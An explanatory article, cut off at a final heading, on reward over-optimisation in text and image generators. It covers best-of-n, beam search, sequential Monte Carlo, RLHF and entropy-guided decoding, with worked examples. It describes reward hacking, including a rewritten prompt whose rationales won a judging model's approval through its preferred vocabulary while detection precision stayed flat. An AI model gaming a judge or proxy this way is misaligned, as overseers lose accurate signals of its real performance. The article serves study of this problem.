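# Reward over-optimisation in generation: how pushing a proxy score too hard costs diversity and quality

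## What does it mean to optimise a generator against a proxy score?

Developers optimise text and image generators against a numerical score that stands in for what they want. Past some point, further optimisation raises the score but makes the outputs worse, a failure called reward over-optimisation. The outputs often also become more alike, which is a separate problem with a partly separate cause.

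A generator is a model that defines a probability distribution over possible outputs and that a computer can sample from. A language model builds its distribution one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a complete answer $y$ is the product of those steps:

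$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; p(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \cdots$$

A generator can produce different samples from the same prompt. An image generator, for example, defines a distribution over pictures for each caption, and usually works on the whole canvas at once. The reference model is the generator before it is optimised against a score.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through a case with five possible outputs, which is small enough to compute exactly. Suppose these are answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" The numbers below come from the paper, but the wording of the answers is invented.

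| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It reflects the sea." | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| "Something to do with the air." | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| "Air scatters blue light more than red." | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| The same explanation under three paragraphs of padding | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| A page of physics terms that explains almost nothing | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

True quality is whatever the user wants. The proxy score is the measurable quantity a developer optimises instead, and here it overrates length and technical vocabulary. A common proxy is a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Other proxies include the probability a language model assigns to its own text and its uncertainty about the next token. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) describe two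 layers of substitution, in which a reward function approximates what the user would accept and a learned scorer approximates the reward function. To see the difference between proxy and true quality, experimenters need an independent measure of true quality, such as human ratings, the share of correct answers, or a second "gold" reward model that stands in for the human judges.

The score can change the answer to the sky prompt in several ways. In selection, a program draws a few finished answers and returns the one with the highest score, leaving the model unchanged. Guided search scores unfinished answers, continuing "Air scatters" and dropping "It reflects". Retraining changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable on every later draw. Wahi adds a fourth method, rewriting the standing instructions. In a production example, a revised prompt raised the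 rate at which a judging model approved the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% because the rationales now used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly the score decides which output the user receives. For selection on the sky prompt, the number of draws sets this pressure. With one draw, the average proxy score is 0.30 and the average true quality is 0.31. With eight draws, the proxy rises to 0.78 and quality reaches its peak of 0.68. With a hundred draws, the proxy reaches 0.95 but quality falls to 0.29, slightly worse than with no selection. With several thousand, the program returns the page of physics terms almost every time. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where true quality begins to fall, which here is eight draws. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling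 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall with real language models.

A flaw in a proxy has this effect only if it puts answers in the wrong order. As Wahi points out, a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it does no harm.

The general hazard is called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. McIntyre (2000) attributes the broader version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who followed Keith Hoskin. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) discusses the auditing of British universities.

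### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities describe what optimisation does to a distribution. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. KL divergence measures how far a new distribution $q$ has moved from an old one $p$:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

With natural logarithms the unit of both is the nat.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model scores three candidate tokens 3, 2 and 0. To turn these scores into probabilities, a program divides each by a number called the temperature, exponentiates the results and rescales them to sum to one. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, with an entropy of 0.71 nats. At temperature 0.5, they are 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002, and the entropy drops to 0.38. With three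 tokens, entropy can range from zero, when the program always takes the top token, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely.

The lower-temperature distribution has a KL divergence of 0.09 nats from the temperature-1 distribution, and always taking the top token gives a divergence of 0.35 nats. The second figure is $\ln(1/0.705)$, because the top token's probability rises from 0.705 to 1.

KL divergence does not show whether a move was good. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, where the proxy overrates only the second. Shifting to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 gives a KL divergence of 0.280 nats and takes weight off the overrated output. Shifting to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 gives a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats, but it exploits the proxy by adding weight to the overrated output.

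### How the methods work

Greedy search takes the best-scoring option at each step and never goes back. In ordinary text generation the score is the model's own next-token probability, so greedy search always picks the first of Ji and colleagues' three tokens. This is the same as sampling at temperature zero, so greedy search has no separate setting to adjust. A program can instead draw several candidate continuations at each step and keep the one with the highest score from an outside scorer. The number of candidates then controls how hard the program optimises against that score. Diffusion language models fill in blanked-out positions in any order, and *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (2025) defines greedy decoding for them as filling in the position with the highest probability at each step.

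Choosing the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the opening token A has probability 0.6 but its best continuation only 0.4, while B has probability 0.4 and a continuation of probability 0.9. Greedy search picks A and ends with an answer of probability 0.24, missing the one at 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping a fixed number of partial answers, called the width. At each step it extends each of them with every possible next token, scores the results, and keeps the best few. A beam of width two would have kept B. Greedy search is beam search with a width of one, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes in discussing beam search that uses an outside score in place of the model's probabilities.

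Best-of-n draws $n$ complete answers from the reference model and returns the one with the best proxy score, as in the sky example. It doesn't change how the model generates each answer, and raising $n$ increases the optimisation pressure. The KL divergence from the reference model grows slowly with $n$. The usual formula for it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 0.64 nats for four draws and only about 10 for 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried. Later work by Beirami and others, which Welleck and colleagues cite, proved that this formula is an upper bound on the true divergence.

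Sequential Monte Carlo runs several partial answers, called particles, side by side. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, set out the cycle:

1. Extend each particle by sampling its next token or block of tokens.
2. Give each particle a weight that depends on its score.
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, resample: fill the slots again by drawing from the current particles at random, in proportion to their weights.

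Suppose four half-written answers have weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The standard test for step 3 is the effective sample size, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 1.9 out of a possible 4. After resampling, the leading answer will on average fill 2.8 of the four slots, and each copy then continues separately. A low-weight answer may survive by chance, which could not happen in beam search. Because the copies share an opening, the finished samples are not independent, as *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) warns. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues try to restore some variety by proposing new endings for duplicated answers and accepting them with a probability that leaves the target distribution unchanged.

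Sequential Monte Carlo aims to sample from a fixed target, the reference model's probabilities multiplied by a function of the score. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) places it between two cruder options. Reranking finished answers uses the score too late to save any computation, while enforcing a constraint token by token looks only one token ahead and can produce partial answers with no good continuation. The user controls the pressure on the score by setting how steeply weight rises with it. Adding particles brings the samples closer to the same target without making the target more extreme, whereas adding draws in best-of-n increases the pressure. Returning only the top-scoring particle reintroduces that pressure.

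Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT, developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. The policy then samples answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. This repeats many times. Because the reward is only a proxy, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference model, so that training maximises

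$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $r$ the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as a price that the policy pays for raising the probability of responses the reference model found unlikely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. A very large $\beta$ pins the policy to the reference model; as $\beta$ approaches zero the policy goes after reward alone; in between, the ideal solution is the reference distribution tilted towards high-reward answers.

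Training time also controls how far the policy drifts, since it moves further with each update. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty improved true quality no more than stopping earlier would have, though they caution that this could depend on their training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large-scale training for reasoning that succeeded without the penalty. It also notes that a KL limit caps the damage a bad proxy can do but does not improve the proxy.

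### Two kinds of sameness, and two questions

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) ties sustained optimisation pressure to "narrow, repetitive patterns". The phrase covers two problems that need different measurements. One is repetition within a single output, such as a paragraph that loops. The other is sameness across outputs, where each answer reads well but every request gets much the same one.

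For text, unigram entropy detects repetition within one output by measuring the entropy of its word frequencies. "The sea the sea the sea" scores 0.69 nats, while "Air scatters blue light more than red" scores 1.95 because its seven words are all different. But a model that returned the second sentence to every request would score 1.95 each time, so detecting repetition across outputs requires comparing them. One option is to measure self-repetition, which *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes as the exact recurrence of a run of four or more words in different outputs.

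Images need the same two kinds of measure, one for a single picture and one for variety between pictures. Image entropy, one of the metrics in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through $f$-divergence Minimization* (2024), measures how much information a single picture contains, so a flat grey square scores zero. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) measures variety across a set of images generated from one prompt. It computes the similarity of every pair with a perceptual model called DreamSim, then averages one minus the similarity.

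Any experiment with a proxy score therefore raises two questions, whether quality falls and whether variety falls. Quality falls only if the proxy is flawed, but variety can fall even if the proxy is perfect. In the sky example, if the program selects from sixteen draws by true quality, it returns the scattering sentence 94% of the time. Average quality rises to 0.88, close to the best available, while the other four answers almost disappear. Asking people to judge variety directly does not reliably separate the two effects because, as *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* notes, raters tend to confuse the variety of a set of texts with its quality.

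## Why can searching harder for the most probable text make it worse?

The oldest proxy score for generated text is the probability that the model itself gives it. Developers train a language model to assign high probability to text that people wrote, so it seems natural to treat a more probable output as a better one, and to search for the most probable output of all:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y}\; \sum_{t} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

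Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The output $y^{*}$ is the mode of the distribution. (This score covers tokens already chosen, unlike predictive entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the tokens still to come.)

No computer can check every possible output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible 20-token outputs than atoms in the observable universe, as Stahlberg and Byrne note in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019). Programs therefore use beam search to approximate the most probable output. Widening the beam increases the optimisation pressure, because a wider beam is less likely to drop an answer with an improbable opening and so usually finds more probable text.

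### The beam search curse

In the statistical translation systems that preceded neural networks, widening the beam typically improved translations, with diminishing returns. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested whether this was also true of neural systems in eight language pairs. They scored the output with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, with a penalty for output that is too short. Widening the beam helped up to a width that ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Beyond that width, quality fell in almost every case. This decline, which researchers call the beam search curse, happened mainly because the translations became too short.

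Stahlberg and Byrne then wrote a search that always finds the mode. It starts with a complete translation from beam search and explores the other possibilities. Because adding a token can only lower an output's probability, the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. It is too slow for practical use, but it found the mode for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set.

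| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was an empty string for just over half of the sentences. The same was true for 41.2% and 47.7% of sentences with two other kinds of network, and for 25.8% with a larger, highly optimised one. Ordinary beam search avoids this result only because it often misses the most probable translation, as it did for 53.6% of sentences even with a beam width of 100. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these systems needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they considered highly unsatisfactory.

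### Short outputs and near-certain endings

An output's probability is a product of numbers below one, so every extra token lowers it. If a model gives the right token a probability of 80% at each step of a 20-token translation, the whole translation has a probability of $0.8^{20}$, or 1.2%. If the model also gives a 2% chance to stopping before the first word, the empty string is more probable than the translation. A 40-token translation has a probability of only 0.013%, so even a very small chance of stopping immediately can exceed it. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, the empty string was the most probable output for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens.

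Human translators do not submit empty translations, so the 2% probability the model gives to one is an error. Random sampling would produce the empty translation about once in fifty tries, but an exact search returns it every time. Stahlberg and Byrne cite several proposed causes, including poor calibration (the model's probabilities do not match real frequencies) and a training method that underestimates the gap between the right translation and shorter ones.

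They also tested how much of the damage comes from length. When they banned outputs shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many translations were still only 30% to 50% as long as the source, so the bias toward short output extends beyond the empty string. They then made exact search match the length of the translation from a beam of width 10. On the 48% of the test set used for this comparison, both methods scored 37.0, so finding the most probable translation did not lower the score when length was fixed.

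A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. On the same sentences, it raised the quality score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, still below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne take the remaining gap as a sign of a deeper modelling fault. However, the gap is small, and beam search with a width of 10 and the normalised score reached only 36.3. Normalisation solved less of the problem in Koehn and Knowles's experiments. It raised the best beam width to between 30 and 50 for almost every language pair, but quality still fell at larger widths.

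Noisy training data may also contribute, according to an argument by Ott and colleagues (2018) that Stahlberg and Byrne cite. Some "translations" in the data merely repeat the source sentence. Suppose a model has seen enough of these to assign a 1% probability to starting a copy, and then 99% to each subsequent copied token. A 20-token copy then has a probability of about 0.8%. A good 20-token translation in which each token has a probability of 70% comes to about 0.08%, a tenth as much. Greedy search never starts the copy because other first tokens are more probable. A wide beam can keep the copy as a candidate until it becomes more probable than the alternatives.

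The empty string follows the same pattern. Ending the text immediately is an improbable step, but no later tokens follow to lower the probability further. In both cases the likelihood score is a flawed proxy for quality, and searching harder finds bad text that scores well.

### The most probable sequence can be atypical

The mode can also be a strange choice when the model is perfect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. That sequence has a probability of $0.6^{100}$, about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$, which makes it eleven million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads, and together they come up 8% of the time. About 97% of all runs contain between 50 and 70 heads, and in practice nobody will ever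 see a run of 100.

The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a head has a surprisal of 0.51 nats and a tail 0.92. A typical sequence averages about 0.67 nats per toss, which is the coin's entropy, while the most probable sequence, all heads, averages 0.51. Searching for the most probable sequence removes every tail, although the coin normally lands tails 40% of the time.

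Human writing also contains a steady share of words that a reader could not have guessed. A model that had learned human writing perfectly would reproduce that share when sampled, but searching for its most probable text would remove those words. Better training can correct the probability a model gives to an empty translation, but it cannot make the most probable text in a spread-out distribution resemble a typical sample.

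### Why small beams work

If the mode is so poor, the success of beam search in translation needs an explanation. Missing the mode cannot be the whole of it, since a program could miss the mode by returning nonsense. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, looked for a score that beam search does maximise. For greedy search, they found

$$\ln p(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_t \left(u_t(y_t) - \min_{y'} u_t(y')\right)^2$$

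where $u_t$ is the surprisal at step $t$. The penalty grows with the square of the difference between the chosen token's surprisal and the lowest one available. With $\lambda$ at zero, the best output is the mode. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the best output becomes the greedy one. A similar penalty on sets of partial outputs gives beam search.

In the earlier 20-token example, the empty string has a total surprisal of 3.91 nats, against 4.46 for the full translation, so it is more probable. But all its surprisal falls in one step, 3.69 nats above the best available token, which gives a squared penalty of 13.6 before multiplying by $\lambda$. The full translation takes the top token at every step, so its penalty is zero. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.04 therefore gives the full translation the better score.

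Meister and colleagues connect this to a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In their translation experiments, evenness of surprisal correlated strongly with BLEU. Exact search with a penalty for unevenness did about as well as beam search, and the penalties also reduced the decline in quality at large beam widths. On this account, a small beam works because it rules out outputs that reach a high total probability by taking one very improbable step.

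Favouring even surprisal does not rule out the all-heads sequence in the coin example, because every toss in that sequence has the same surprisal. Greedy search also returns it. The explanation fits translation, where the source sentence determines most of the content, but evenness offers less protection in free writing.

### Tasks with few right answers

A wide beam does not always make the output worse. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared translation with grammar correction, using the same network design for both. A sentence usually has many good translations but only a few good corrections. They measured this ambiguity by counting the edits needed to turn one human answer into another for the same input, then dividing by the average length. Translation was much more ambiguous by this measure.

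Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped steeply. Grammar correction improved up to a width of about 10 and then levelled off. Beyond that width, beam search always found the most probable output in grammar correction. In translation, a width of 500 still missed it for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair.

The grammar model gave its most probable correction about 40% of the probability, on average. In a task like this, the most probable output is also a typical one, just as 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time usually give 100 heads. When an input has many good answers, they split the probability between them, so an odd output can be more probable than any one of them.

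Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, found a similar exception in a task where a model produces the right form of a word, such as "sang" from "sing". Greedy search alone often found the most probable output, which was almost never the empty string.

Ambiguity may not be the only reason. An inflected word is short, and a corrected sentence is usually about as long as the original, so the bias towards short outputs can have little effect in either task. Stahlberg and colleagues do find that ambiguity matters within a task. Among translations, more ambiguous inputs had more greedy search errors, though the rank correlation was only 0.24. More ambiguous inputs also had less probability in their 100 best outputs, and this correlation was stronger, at −0.53.

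Searching for more probable text can fail to improve accuracy even when a question has a single right answer. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic. Their beam search sampled whole reasoning steps at temperature 0.7 and scored them by perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token. Averaging removes the automatic advantage of short text. Even so, widening the beam from 1 to 4 changed the models' accuracy by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 percentage points. The two drops are only about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors, so the result is better evidence that likelihood gave no benefit than that it did harm. In 25 cases where the single sample was right and the wide beam wrong, the wrong answer consistently had the lower perplexity,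 which shows that fluent, predictable reasoning can still contain a mistake.

### Repetition in longer text

In stories and conversation, maximising likelihood often makes the text loop. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) drew wide attention to this by showing that beam search and low-temperature sampling can produce bland, repetitive text. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) still describes beam search as prone to repetition, and recommends it for translation and summarisation, where output length is fairly predictable, rather than for dialogue and stories.

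In continuous text, repetition plays the same role as the near-certain ending. Each time a model repeats a sentence, the probability of repeating it again tends to rise, so each token in the loop soon barely lowers the text's total probability. Anything new would lower it more, so a search based only on probability stays in the loop. Sampling at a higher temperature eventually leaves the loop by chance.

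Loops are sameness within one output. Greedy search also removes variety across outputs, since it returns the same text for a prompt every time.

Looping became less severe as models grew and developers improved the data used to teach them to follow instructions. It returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

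Every model looped at low temperature. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. The small OpenThinker3 model looped in 30%, but QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it had learned from, looped in only 4%. The small OpenThinker3 model also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of responses to the hardest and 13% of responses to the easiest. Raising the temperature largely removed the loops in all the models.

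The gap between student and teacher suggests that the student learned some things wrongly. To study how such errors cause loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on walks through a graph. Five paths lead out from a central node, and one reaches the goal. In the training walks, the right path had a probability of 0.7 at this node, and going back to the start had 0.3. The network could not learn which path was right, so it divided the 0.7 among all five, giving each about 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, became the most probable move. Greedy search kept moving between the start and the central node and reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, while picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. Similarly, restating a known fact may be easy for a reasoning model, while the right next step of a proof may be one of many that the model cannot tell apart.

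Another version of the task did not have this difficulty. Each training walk took one of the five paths at random and tried again after a wrong choice. The trained network's probabilities were close to the correct 20% each, but small errors persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy search kept returning to the same paths. Greedy search reached the goal in 44% of tests, compared with about 99% for sampling at every positive temperature tried. Eliminating the errors would not have fixed this, because with five options tied at 20%, a program that always breaks the tie in the same way would repeat its first choice forever. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to favour untried paths, greedy search succeeded every time.

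Raising the temperature is therefore only a partial remedy. In a variant of the harder task where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, sampling at temperature 1 took an average of 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a network that had learned the walks perfectly. The randomness got the network out of its loops, but the network still gave too little probability to the moves that made progress.

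### Do current models still loop?

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a test of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of decimal places and logic puzzles with circular statements. Open reasoning models, sampled at temperature 0.6, looped on 15% to 62% of them. Commercial models at default settings did better. With reasoning modes on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, though MiMo-V2-Flash reached 23.4%. On two ordinary benchmarks, most commercial models never looped. Higher temperatures reduced looping in open models, but loops of repeating digits persisted even at temperature 1.

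That comparison did not run any of the models, commercial or open, greedily, so its figures do not show what happens at temperature zero. The commercial models date from 2025, but developers' advice suggests that the risk of looping remains in later models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower settings may cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning.

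Developers can no longer choose the temperature in later Gemini models. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* says the system ignores any custom temperature. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove the setting from their code, without giving a reason. Outside researchers can therefore no longer use the setting to test whether these models loop under greedy decoding.

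## What happens when a text generator always takes its least uncertain path?

A program can use predictive entropy to guide generation, favouring routes that leave the model less uncertain about the remaining text, instead of searching for probable text. The theory is that lower uncertainty leads to better answers. Much of the work on this proxy uses masked diffusion language models, which can write in any order and so reach a finished text by many routes.

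To train such a model, developers replace a random share of the tokens in real text with a mask symbol, and the network learns to restore them from the tokens still visible. Generation starts with every position masked. At each step, the network gives a probability distribution for every masked position. The program fills in one or more of these positions, and the network predicts the rest again with the new tokens as context. LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, works this way, and most experiments on decoding order use it.

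Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* that the order in which blanks are filled would not affect the distribution of finished texts if predictions were perfectly consistent and the program filled one blank at a time. In practice, programs often fill several blanks at once to save time. Suppose two blanks should hold "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. Even if the network predicts the right probabilities for each blank, a program that draws both words in the same step will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues (2026) note in *DiLaDiff* that this problem is worst early on, when there is little context.

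Order also matters when the program fills one blank at a time, because the network predicts some blanks badly. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a random order forced LLaDA to choose the thirtieth token with only the first known, the resulting mathematics had dangling operators and missing numbers. Many programs therefore start with the blank the network predicts with the most confidence.

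### Measuring the uncertainty of a whole path

Filling in the surest blank looks only one step ahead. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decoding Paths in Masked Diffusion Models by Quantifying Uncertainty*, proposed a score for the whole route. Let $z_t$ be a partly filled text and $M_t$ its set of blanks. The state entropy is the average entropy of the model's predictions for those blanks:

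$$h(z_t) = \frac{1}{|M_t|} \sum_{\ell \in M_t} H\big(p(x^{\ell} \mid z_t)\big)$$

If three blanks have entropies of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 nats, the state entropy is 0.5. The path entropy is the average state entropy over all $N$ steps of a route $\tau$:

$$H(\tau) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h(z_{t_i})$$

State entropy ignores how blanks constrain each other. In the city example, each blank has an entropy of 0.69 nats, for a sum of 1.39, but the pair has only 0.69 because the first word determines the second. Chen and colleagues prove that the sum is never smaller than the true joint uncertainty, so low state entropy still guarantees that the model has few options left.

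Path entropy was checked against an outside measure, generative perplexity, on thousands of 1,024-token texts from a small diffusion model of about 130 million parameters. Generative perplexity is lower when a second model, here GPT-2 Large, predicts the text better. The correlation between path entropy and the logarithm of perplexity was between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on the number of steps. Path entropy is therefore a good stand-in for perplexity on ordinary samples, though perplexity is only an indirect measure of quality.

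### Gentle and greedy ways to lower it

Chen and colleagues' version of best-of-n selects the candidate with the lowest path entropy. Their sequential Monte Carlo method starts every particle as a fully masked canvas, resamples the particles at fixed intervals with weights based on state entropy, and then returns the text with the lowest path entropy.

Each weight comes from a reward between 0 and 1, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\log V$ the largest possible entropy:

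$$r_m = 1 - \frac{h(z^{(m)})}{\log V} \qquad\qquad w_m = \frac{\exp(\lambda r_m)}{\sum_j \exp(\lambda r_j)}$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls the optimisation pressure. At $\lambda = 5$, the value in most of the reasoning experiments, a particle with 20% of the maximum entropy gets a weight of 0.73 and one with 40% gets 0.27, so the more uncertain particle still has a fair chance of surviving.

For contrast, Chen and colleagues also minimised entropy greedily, using a fixed number of candidates and, in some runs, a beam. They measured repetition with unigram entropy. All runs in this comparison used 256 steps.

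| Method | Perplexity (GPT-2 Large) | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 68.5 | 5.45 |
| Best-of-4 | 52.3 | 5.39 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 4 particles | 53.4 | 5.46 |
| Greedy, 2 candidates | 32.7 | 5.17 |
| Greedy, 4 candidates | 19.9 | 4.83 |
| Greedy, 8 candidates | 14.0 | 4.59 |
| Greedy, 16 candidates | 10.6 | 4.40 |
| Greedy, 8 candidates, beam of 8 | 7.9 | 3.84 |

The gentle methods cut perplexity by over a fifth with almost no change in unigram entropy. Greedy search cut perplexity by up to 88% but made the text much more repetitive. A 1,024-token text would have a unigram entropy of 5.45 nats if it used 233 different tokens equally often, and 3.84 nats if it used only 47. The table doesn't show how similar separate outputs became to one another.

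The sequential Monte Carlo run in this table applied very little optimisation pressure. It was set to resample every 128 steps out of 256, but the algorithm skips resampling at the end, so it resampled only once. Resampling the same four particles every 8 steps lowered perplexity to 43.9 and unigram entropy to 5.31. Resampling eight particles every 32 steps lowered perplexity to 40.4, also with a unigram entropy of 5.31. Sequential Monte Carlo therefore also produces more repetitive text as perplexity falls when it resamples more often. No sequential Monte Carlo run with a reported unigram entropy reached the mildest greedy run's perplexity of 32.7, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of greedy choice from that of greater pressure.

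Extra computation probably does not explain the difference. Chen and colleagues timed the gentle methods but not greedy search. On one graphics card, with candidates run in parallel, plain sampling took 8.0 seconds, best-of-4 took 11.2 and sequential Monte Carlo with four particles took 12.1. If greedy search calls the network once per candidate at every step, running it with four candidates takes about as much computation as best-of-4, yet it lowered perplexity to 19.9, compared with 52.3 for best-of-4. Greedy search lowers perplexity more with the same computation because it applies the score at every step. The beam runs may have needed far more computation.

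Chen and colleagues did not score the greedy texts for quality or show them to human readers, and they did not test this kind of greedy search on tasks with right answers. The table shows that repetition rises sharply under greedy search. Readers probably would not like a 1,024-token text with so few distinct words, but the point at which quality began to fall is unknown.

### Should the entropy match that of real text?

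Chen and colleagues argue that the path entropy of generated text should match that of real text. To measure the level for real text, they mask each text step by step, record the model's state entropy at each stage, and average over many texts to get $\mu_{\text{real}}$. The corresponding average for generated texts is $\mu_{\text{gen}}$. They expect $\mu_{\text{gen}}$ to start higher than $\mu_{\text{real}}$, because small errors accumulate during generation and leave the model in unfamiliar, uncertain states. Lowering entropy would bring generated text closer to real text until the two averages match. Lowering it further would push $\mu_{\text{gen}}$ below $\mu_{\text{real}}$ and widen the gap again.

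The mathematical support is an inequality, in which $P_{\text{real}}$ and $P_{\text{gen}}$ are the distributions of real and generated paths, and $B$ is an upper limit on path entropy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{real}} \,\|\, P_{\text{gen}}) \;\geq\; \frac{(\mu_{\text{gen}} - \mu_{\text{real}})^2}{2B^2}$$

If the averages differ, the distributions must differ, but distributions with the same average can still be dissimilar. A generator that wrote repetitive loops half the time and nonsense the other half could have exactly the right average. Closing the gap between the averages reduces the minimum possible divergence between the distributions, but may not reduce the actual divergence.

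The floor is also very low. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $B$ is about 10.8 nats, so a one-nat gap in path entropy implies a divergence of at least 0.004 nats. By comparison, choosing the best of four candidates can produce a divergence of up to 0.64 nats.

A further theorem states that exactly one value of $\lambda$ makes the averages match. The proof considers one round of resampling from a fixed set of particles. Raising $\lambda$ gives more weight to the particles with low entropy, so the expected entropy after resampling falls steadily and can equal the target at only one value of $\lambda$. The slope is minus the variance of the entropies, which is negative unless all the particles have the same entropy.

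This works only if the target lies between the particles' average entropy and their lowest. Suppose four particles have entropies of 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6. With the proof's weights of $\exp(-\lambda h)$, a $\lambda$ of about 2.1 reaches a target of 5.2. No $\lambda$ can reach a target of 4.8, because resampling only copies existing particles. The proof assumes that the target is in range. It also does not cover a full run, where each round of resampling changes the particles that the next round can choose from.

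A right level of path entropy is still plausible. The coin example makes the same point about likelihood, because when a coin is biased towards heads, a typical run of tosses is less probable than all heads. But Chen and colleagues' tables give path entropies only for generated text, not for real text, so their results cannot show whether greedy search pushed entropy too low, or at how many candidates this began.

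### When the surest blank is the end of the text

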